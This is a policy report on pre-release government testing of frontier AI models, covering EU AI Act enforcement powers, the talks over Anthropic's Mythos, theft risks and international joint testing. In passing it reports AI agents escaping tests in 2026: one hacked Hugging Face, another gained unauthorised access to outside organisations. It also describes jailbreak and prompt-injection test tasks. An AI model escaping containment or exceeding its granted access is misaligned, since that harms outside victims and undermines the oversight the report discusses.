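The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm across the EU. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find faults, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

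Enforcement normally begins with a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask for a developer's documents about a model and anything else it needs to check that the developer is following the rules. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can also test a model itself. It may do so to check compliance if the documents were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code.

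The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took its final form in July, describes what this access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply with a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which would help keep sensitive questions from the company.

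On paper these terms are more generous than those of any published voluntary agreement. The AI Office would also need people able to use them. In June it had more than 140 staff. Just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. UK AISI's technical team is more than twice the size of that unit and has none of the AI Office's regulatory duties.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This check on independence could exclude some of the most useful experts, because the private firms that know the leading models best have often learned about them by testing them for the developers.

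Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The fines under South Korea's AI law are negligible by comparison. The Commission must let the developer respond before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

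### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves many practical questions open, such as how long outside testers should have with a model, and the Code of Practice answers some of them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Article 101 gives developers another reason to sign, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

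The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment that must come before its European release. The evaluators should get adequate time (usually at least 20 business days), computing power and information. Where appropriate, they should also get the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

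A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found no qualified testers, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The developer chooses the evaluators and can hire a private firm, because the Code does not require it to choose the AI Office or any other public body. UK AISI might also qualify. If so, a British test could help an American company meet its European duties while the AI Office waited for the written results.

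The developer must put those results in a Model Report, along with any available reports by the outside evaluators and an explanation of why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the European market, but a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code's stated reason for this concession is to make it easier to put models on the market, so its drafters evidently took the risk of delaying releases seriously.

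Signatories may also black out parts of the report if national security laws that bind them require it. American law could therefore limit what European officials can read about an American company's model on sale in Europe.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This access could help academics and smaller institutes that now depend on ordinary customer accounts, but it comes too late to change the release.

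Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans to launch a model in Europe on 1 April. Its chosen evaluators should start in early March. The AI Office gets the interim report around 1 April and the full report by about 22 April. If its staff find a gap, they can request documents, wait for the answers, consult the Board and issue a decision requiring access. They would probably not get the model before June. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, so customers might already be moving to the next version by the time the AI Office started testing.

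CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. That is fair for its provisions on outside evaluation and reporting, but the chapter does much less to give government testers access to a model before release.

### Whether the law reaches an unreleased model

The main obstacle to legally required pre-release access is that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, points to a second exclusion for such research in Article 2(8), which sets the Act's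 scope.

On the plain reading, a model that a developer is still testing in California is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act. Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models, so the AI Office could not use it to demand access until the model was released.

One argument for a wider reading is that Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would have little effect if the law never applied before a sale. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the duty falls on developers of models the Act already covers, and that "development" refers to the further training such models often get after release.

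Internal use can also bring a model under the AI Act before release. A developer may use an unreleased model for months on its own code or customer service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for a model built into the developer's own products but otherwise used only for internal processes. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can apply to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies therefore can't assume the law doesn't apply to a model they keep in-house.

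This argument is quite strong for a model that already does a developer's routine work, but much weaker for one that has just finished training and has only been tested. Government testers would usually most like to see a model at that stage.

The dispute became urgent after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. The Commission says its rules give regulators the tools they need. But Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers said the research exemption puts testing out of the AI Act's reach.

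The answer may depend on whether the model had been released. The exclusion applies to research "before" a model is on the market, so it offers little protection to a developer whose agent escaped while running on a model already on sale in Europe. The developer has a much better defence if the agent was running on an unreleased model. The victims' losses would be the same either way, which is a good argument for changing the law but not for ignoring the distinction it currently makes.

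The AI Office can learn about a model before its release in a few ways, but none of them gives it access to the model. A developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the test for systemic risk, or when the developer learns that it will, and this can happen before release. A signatory must also settle its safety framework, which describes how it manages risk, at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and send it to the AI Office within five business days of settling it. The Office should then have the framework about a week before the launch.

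The July regulation also gives the Commission a stronger power. In an urgent case, it can stop a developer from making a model available on the market before formal proceedings begin, if it has evidence of a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power is best suited to models already on the market, since a developer can hardly have broken rules that do not yet apply to it. Even so, officials who can halt a launch on its first day are well placed to ask for access a month earlier. A developer might agree in order to avoid the risk of a halt, and the arrangement would be voluntary in roughly the same way as OpenAI's compliance with American requests. There is no public sign that the AI Office has tried this.

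In July, the British AI minister told MPs that he knew of no foreign country with statutory pre-release access. At the time, the EU AI Office's powers were 25 days from taking effect. By early December, there was still no public example of the EU using them to get access to a model.

### The European talks over Mythos

The EU spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and for most of that time the AI Office could not yet use its powers. The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a French article of 11 September, refers to five months of negotiations. That would put the start in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the text of the article dates the discussions from June. Both dates may be right if officials first asked about Mythos Preview and then about Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to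 selected partners on 9 June.

In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The American export order then cut off foreign users for 18 days, and Europe did not immediately get access when the order was withdrawn.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. On 10 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the agency had access and was testing the model "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) focused on the delay. Anthropic's first partners had received the model 93 days before the announcement, and UK AISI had been using it since at least late July.

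OpenAI had been quicker. Regnier said ENISA already had the company's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. He gave no date, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency received Astra before OpenAI's first customers did.

ENISA received Mythos 5 during a restricted release, so this was not pre-release access. The agency could still measure the model's abilities, warn European companies and look for weaknesses in their software.

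Anthropic may have preferred to give access to ENISA, which helps EU countries defend their networks, because the agency has no power to fine a developer under the AI Act. That would fit the argument that developers show more to testers who can't punish them. ENISA is also the obvious European agency to examine a model known for hacking. It supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, but the terms of access are unpublished, so it is unclear whether ENISA may pass on what it finds.

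ENISA got access within six weeks of the start of the new law's enforcement, but the law may not be the reason. Article 55, to which BDM links the access, sets out developers' duties and gives no agency a right to examine a model. The Commission can demand access under Article 92, but no public account reports that it did. Regnier's words suggest that the access was negotiated, and Anthropic had made its first offer before the Commission's powers began. Still, everyone in the talks knew by June that the powers were coming, and a company may be more willing to offer access if it expects to be required to give it later.

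The Commission might have had a good legal claim to access Mythos 5 by then. Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of the same model, was already on general sale. Under the Code, versions of a model with few or no safeguards generally count as part of the model when developers assess its risks. The Commission could argue that selling Fable 5 in Europe therefore brought Mythos 5 under the AI Office's authority. Anthropic could reply that the two are separate products and that the Code's definitions don't decide the meaning of the Act.

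The EU would have found it harder to claim access to Mythos 5.1, which had gone only to American organisations. ENISA did not have it when the Commission announced the agency's access to Mythos 5. A model that no European can buy is arguably not on the European market, even if many Americans use it. The EU's market gives it the most influence over models that developers want to sell there, but the models that most worry security officials may not be for sale. The law made little visible difference in this case, since UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

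### The first requests for information

The AI Office began to use its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

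In a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. One subject of the requests was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting that day on European Commission concerns about loss of control and how well people can monitor advanced models. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

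The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both had supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. It is unclear whether these were the requests Virkkunen had confirmed in September or a second set.

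When a company's voluntary answer is unsatisfactory, the British government can ask again. Legal power lets the AI Office add a deadline and a possible fine to its request, and another inadequate answer meets one of the two conditions for the Office to test the model itself.

The question about external evaluation could be especially useful, because a full answer might require a developer to say which outsiders tested a model, for how long and with which safeguards. British and American officials know parts of this from their own tests, but the public record has many gaps. The AI Office could end up with the best overview of pre-release testing anywhere, even if it had done no such testing itself. It would have to protect business secrets, however, so the public might not learn much more.

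The Commission may soon go further and open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could do so that month, though the decision might slip into January. The companies would probably raise the research exemption in their defence. A ruling on that exemption could do more than any agreement over Mythos to settle whether Europe can demand access to unreleased models.

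### Whether regulation keeps models out of Europe

Critics of the European approach argue that the threat of large fines from a regulator may lead a developer to release a model in Europe late or not at all, which would leave the EU without the product or the test.

Companies have blamed European rules for delays. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an upcoming Llama model that could handle images in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features that year, citing the EU's digital competition law. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

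The two product delays are poor evidence about the duty to give access, because both came before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's main difficulty was reportedly with data protection. They show that a large company will sometimes leave European customers waiting, so the threat is credible. They also show that a company's explanation is hard to check, since a firm that is short of computing power or wants looser rules also has reason to blame the regulator.

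The Commission takes the opposite view of its Code. In July 2025, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Virkkunen had called the Code an important step in making advanced models available in Europe. She argued that developers had helped to design it and would get a clear route to compliance. A company that knows what the regulator expects can plan its launch accordingly. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support her to some extent, because none of them abandoned the European market. But signing the Code is much easier than delaying a launch for a month to complete the tests it calls for.

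The 93-day delay in getting Mythos 5 to Europe doesn't settle the argument. The AI Act may have made Anthropic more cautious, but American restrictions account for at least 18 of those days and probably some of the rest. Japan had no comparable law and still waited eight weeks for Mythos Preview. OpenAI faced the same European fines as Anthropic but gave ENISA its latest models earlier, so the law alone can't explain the difference between the two companies.

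How much harm a delay does also depends on how developers arrange their testing. If a company gives evaluators four weeks before a worldwide launch, Europeans get the model on the same day as everyone else. If it launches in the United States first and does the longer tests only for Europe, Europeans wait four weeks while Americans use the model before those tests are finished. The Code allows the second approach but doesn't require it. A developer that already gives UK AISI or CAISI several weeks would have little extra to do, provided those tests met the Code's standards.

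The worst conflict could arise if two governments made incompatible demands. If the United States again required a licence to supply a model abroad, and refused one for European officials, a developer could not give the AI Office the access that the office can demand under Article 92 without breaking American law. The developer would have to risk an American penalty or a European fine, or stop offering the model in Europe. No company has yet had to make that choice, because the June export order ended a month before the AI Office's powers began.

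## The view that theft and rivalry set the limits, with China as the main case

Each institute that receives an unreleased model is another place from which the model, its written reasoning or its test results can leak. On this view, developers therefore keep the list of testers short and would never include a rival state, especially not for a model that finds flaws in software. China is the main case, and there is no public record of an American developer giving China's institute an unreleased model.

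The argument about theft applies to friendly countries too. A developer could trust Singapore's government completely and still worry about the security of its institute's computers, because a spy who can't break into the US National Security Agency might be able to break into a small institute on a university campus.

### What can leak, and how

The worst loss would be the model's weights. Whoever steals them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch it off. A tester that only sends queries over a network never holds the weights, so a thief who broke into its offices could take passwords and transcripts but not the model. The danger arises when the developer installs the model on the tester's own machines, which a government may want for classified work. The EU's July regulation also lets the European Commission ask for the weights.

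Someone who can only query a model can still copy it through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model to imitate the answers. On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a report in which two Republican chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen aren't neutral, because they want tougher measures against Chinese AI. A copier with a few hundred customer accounts hardly needs an institute's access. But an institute's transcripts would be unusually good training material, because they are very long and may include the raw reasoning and the answers that safeguards would have blocked.

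A rival state would also need only query access to exploit a model's hacking ability before release. With a month's head start, it could search widely used software for flaws, tell nobody, and still know about them after the developer closed its account. A friendly institute presumably wouldn't do this, but someone who stole its login could. Logs would be of limited help in spotting the thief, because cyber testers also get the model to attack things, so a thief's queries may look much like theirs.

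Test results can leak even if nobody gains access to the model. A leaked report may reveal how to get past a safeguard that the developer has not yet repaired, or how far ahead of a rival's model the tested model is. Test questions are also worth stealing, because a developer that trains on them will get a good but meaningless score.

An extra tester adds less risk when many others already have the model. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 2% with two testers, and a third raises it to about 3%. With 150 holders the chance is about 78%, and one more adds only 0.2 percentage points. The argument therefore explains why so few institutes test models before release much better than it explains why an institute should be left out of a restricted release to 150 organisations. However, an institute that gets the model with reduced safeguards is a more dangerous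 holder than a bank, so counting holders understates its share of the risk.

The best-known suspected leak has not been linked to a government tester. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the June export order came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. It was unclear which group it was or how it got in. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that the evidence was also unclear. Anthropic, which prohibits use of its products from within China, said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. If such a group did reach Mythos, a customer's account would have been an easier way in than an institute, because far more customers than institutes had the models.

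### Safeguards in government testing

Some precautions are public. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, which normally means cleared staff and secure premises, though NIST's announcement describes neither. UK AISI promised tighter controls after its agents attacked a real software project in July 2026. That incident also showed that a model can do damage from a tester's premises even if nobody steals it.

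Any detailed rules on secure rooms, staff clearance and logging are probably in the agreements between institutes and developers. Most of these are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the institutes with the most access also have the best security, as this view predicts. Logging is a point of conflict because a developer worried about theft wants a record of what testers do with its model, while the EU's July regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off.

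### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart body debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, place Tsinghua University at its centre. The university provides the body's address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Andrew Yao, one of its leading figures and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has said publicly that AI will eliminate humanity if people do nothing about it.

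The association's legal standing is unclear. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but they could not establish the exact relationship. They think the loose structure lets the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests a less flattering explanation, that Chinese research institutions lack a common leadership on AI safety and the government may not have decided what it wants.

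China's AI safety institute works mainly on international engagement. At its launch, it had a website only in English, where it offered to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes how the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer gave it a chance to meet foreign counterparts. China is not a member of the international network of institutes.

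When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the association did not appear to be set up to test models. This makes its lack of access weaker evidence for the rivalry view, since a developer has little reason to send a model to a body that doesn't test. But three of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, have evaluated models, and some of this work covers dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons. An American developer choosing testers only for their skill might at least have talked to them.

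Such a developer would also have to ask who else would see the results. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and does some work for the military industry. Nobody outside China could be sure that a finding about an American model would stay with the safety researchers.

Anthropic's ban on use from within China is better evidence of rivalry, because it covers ordinary customers, whose skill at testing is irrelevant. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing wanted to know why Anthropic would not let China use its systems for normal purposes, and that they feared the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon against China. Those fears give Beijing good reason to want to examine the model and Washington equally good reason to refuse.

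### Chinese developers and their own state

Chinese developers do answer to their government, but mainly for what their chatbots say. Rules from 2023 require generative AI providers to carry out safety evaluations, which Singer and colleagues say focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. Services that could influence public opinion must also file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A model could pass such a review and still be very good at breaking into a power station's network.

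It is unclear whether companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI let a state body test for such dangers before release. The association's members may get early copies through their own contacts, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate city-level body, appears to evaluate Chinese models. But Singer and colleagues found the nature and quality of Chinese evaluations hard to judge. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant.

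American politicians suspect closer ties. The House report has one annex on state support for Chinese developers and another on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. If a developer did work closely with the military, the government might examine its models thoroughly before release, though for a purpose other than public safety.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

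The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI and UK AISI can test the models without permission.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to a specialist with ten years' experience. It also ran them on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network on which it had tested Mythos Preview. It then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two release dates. The lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

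The upper figure comes from the network test and the lower one from the short tasks. The institute trusts the network comparison less because there are fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same answer on the model's cyber ability, finding it similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI put DeepSeek V4's lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. This is compatible with the shorter British estimate, because CAISI measured overall ability and UK AISI measured only hacking.

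UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, between its launch and the planned publication of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the network once in ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

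| Chinese model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About eight months behind overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Five months behind on short cyber tasks; on the simulated network, below a model seven months older |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Six months behind overall; four months behind in cyber ability |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Four months behind on short cyber tasks; nearly seven on the simulated network |
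| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Well behind the best American models in cyber ability; ahead of GLM-5.2 |

Kimi K3's 17 steps were one more than the average for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. That lag is within UK AISI's estimated range. But Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April, and UK AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match that jump. By late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind, and cited American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

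The lag gives a rough idea of how much harm a leak would do. UK AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If China stole a new American model on the day its developer finished it, defenders could lose roughly 4 to 7 months of that time. The longer the lag, the more a model is worth stealing and protecting. The price of the Chinese models also matters. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus.

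The institutes also have secrets to protect, including unpublished tests. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the Chinese developers' hosting services, which kept its questions off their servers. The institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They did not explain the problem, but a plausible part of it is that they did not want to show Moonshot unpublished tests.

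This kind of testing depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. The House report calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says Chinese companies have begun to charge for what follows. If they stop publishing weights, American and British testers could at best use the models as paying customers. A Chinese developer would have little reason to give them pre-release access, since Washington is considering restrictions on Chinese models and CAISI's findings could help justify those restrictions. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* links testing to restrictions in its title.

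### Testing between rivals

The counterargument is that rivals still share some dangers. If a model escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist make a virus, the damage will cross borders, so each government would want the other to have caught the problem in testing. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, have issued joint warnings about rogue and misused AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who said talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

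The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chinese officials rebuked Anthropic in August as they set out terms for the talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The foreign ministry rebuked the company again in September, after Dario Amodei described AI development in an essay as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Lim argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards.

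Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to cooperating on pre-release testing.

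Bessent was talking about methods, which two countries can compare without seeing each other's models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. At the meetings in Shenzhen that followed, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent did announce an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports, but a government can accept that without showing anyone a model.

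Some testing methods are safer to share than others. A test of whether a model tries to escape from its test environment would give a rival little it could use as a weapon. A good cyber range is riskier to share, because a developer can train a model on it to make it a better hacker. Cooperation therefore looks most feasible on loss of control and least feasible on the abilities that made Mythos so sensitive.

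Checking the results would be harder than agreeing on the test. If both governments promised to run the same escape test on their countries' new models and exchange the scores, American officials could download a Chinese open-weight model after release and repeat the test. Closed American models can't be downloaded, so Chinese officials would have to trust the score or ask for the access that American developers are least willing to give them.

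## The view that institutes should test together

An institute without pre-release access could still learn about unreleased models if an institute with access tested them and shared the results. Supporters of joint testing want governments to organise this. A few institutes would test each new model before release, others would add expertise that those few lack, and all would see the results.

Joint testing would save developers time. Anthropic's staff were in contact with CAISI and UK AISI every day at the busiest points of their work together. If each institute needs half an hour of a developer's time a day, two institutes take up one hour a day and ten take up five hours, in the weeks before a launch when engineers have the least time to spare. Joint testing would also help small institutes. Canada's has about C$10 million a year, and if it spent that money on copying the British cyber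 ranges, it would mostly repeat British results.

One good laboratory can't do all the testing, however, because languages, laws and common crimes differ between countries. In 2025 Canadian testers checked Cantonese answers to a set of questions meant to catch models that help people break the law. One question concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so that question didn't work as a test there. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) records the Canadians' advice that future tests take account of regional context.

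### The international network

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that ten countries and the EU agreed to create it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, India, Russia and Brazil are not members, and Germany takes part only through the EU.

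The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name, which omits "safety", at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* adds that Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. The coordinator helps shape how members measure AI, and the announcement mentions no power over which members get access to which models.

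The latest known meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. It coincided with the publication of the network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping good records. Members plan to work on agents next. Both the guidance and the planned work concern how to test a model once an institute has access to it.

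### The joint exercises

Members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced every member's role in them and found no later exercise as of October 2026.

The first was a trial run in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says the first two were probably too easy to be useful for comparing good models, but the institutes mainly wanted to practise working together.

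The British, American and Singaporean institutes needed practice at testing together. Their mathematics scores for the same model differed by more than five percentage points, although they had tested it in much the same way. After sharing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

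The teams' scores on the reading test still differed after debugging. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, largely because the Americans had written more detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. A government that received only one of these scores could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for the model's ability.

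The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran both models in every language, and speakers of those languages at the institutes marked the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

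The markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, where about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 below for the other. An institute that tested only in English would have missed these differences between languages.

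The institutes also tried using an AI model to mark the answers, which would save small teams a lot of work. Its marks differed from the human markers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. Britain led a separate set of cyber tests in the same exercise.

The third exercise tested agents, and members published it alongside their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to do something plainly criminal. Others were innocent requests, but either a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or the request left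 out a detail and the agent might send someone's data to the wrong person.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These scores partly reflect lack of skill, because an agent could also fail by being unable to finish an innocent task, as happened with about 30% of innocent tasks in English. The scores also come from a single run. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a result near 46% by about eight points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little. AI markers did worse than in the previous exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the marker and the language.

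In the cyber half, which Britain led, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on 119 public hacking tasks, ten times each. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that this might not hold for more capable models. Nine months later, it didn't hold for Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving near 100 million tokens. Lessons from open models are useful, but they can go out of date before small institutes can apply them to the models that matter most.

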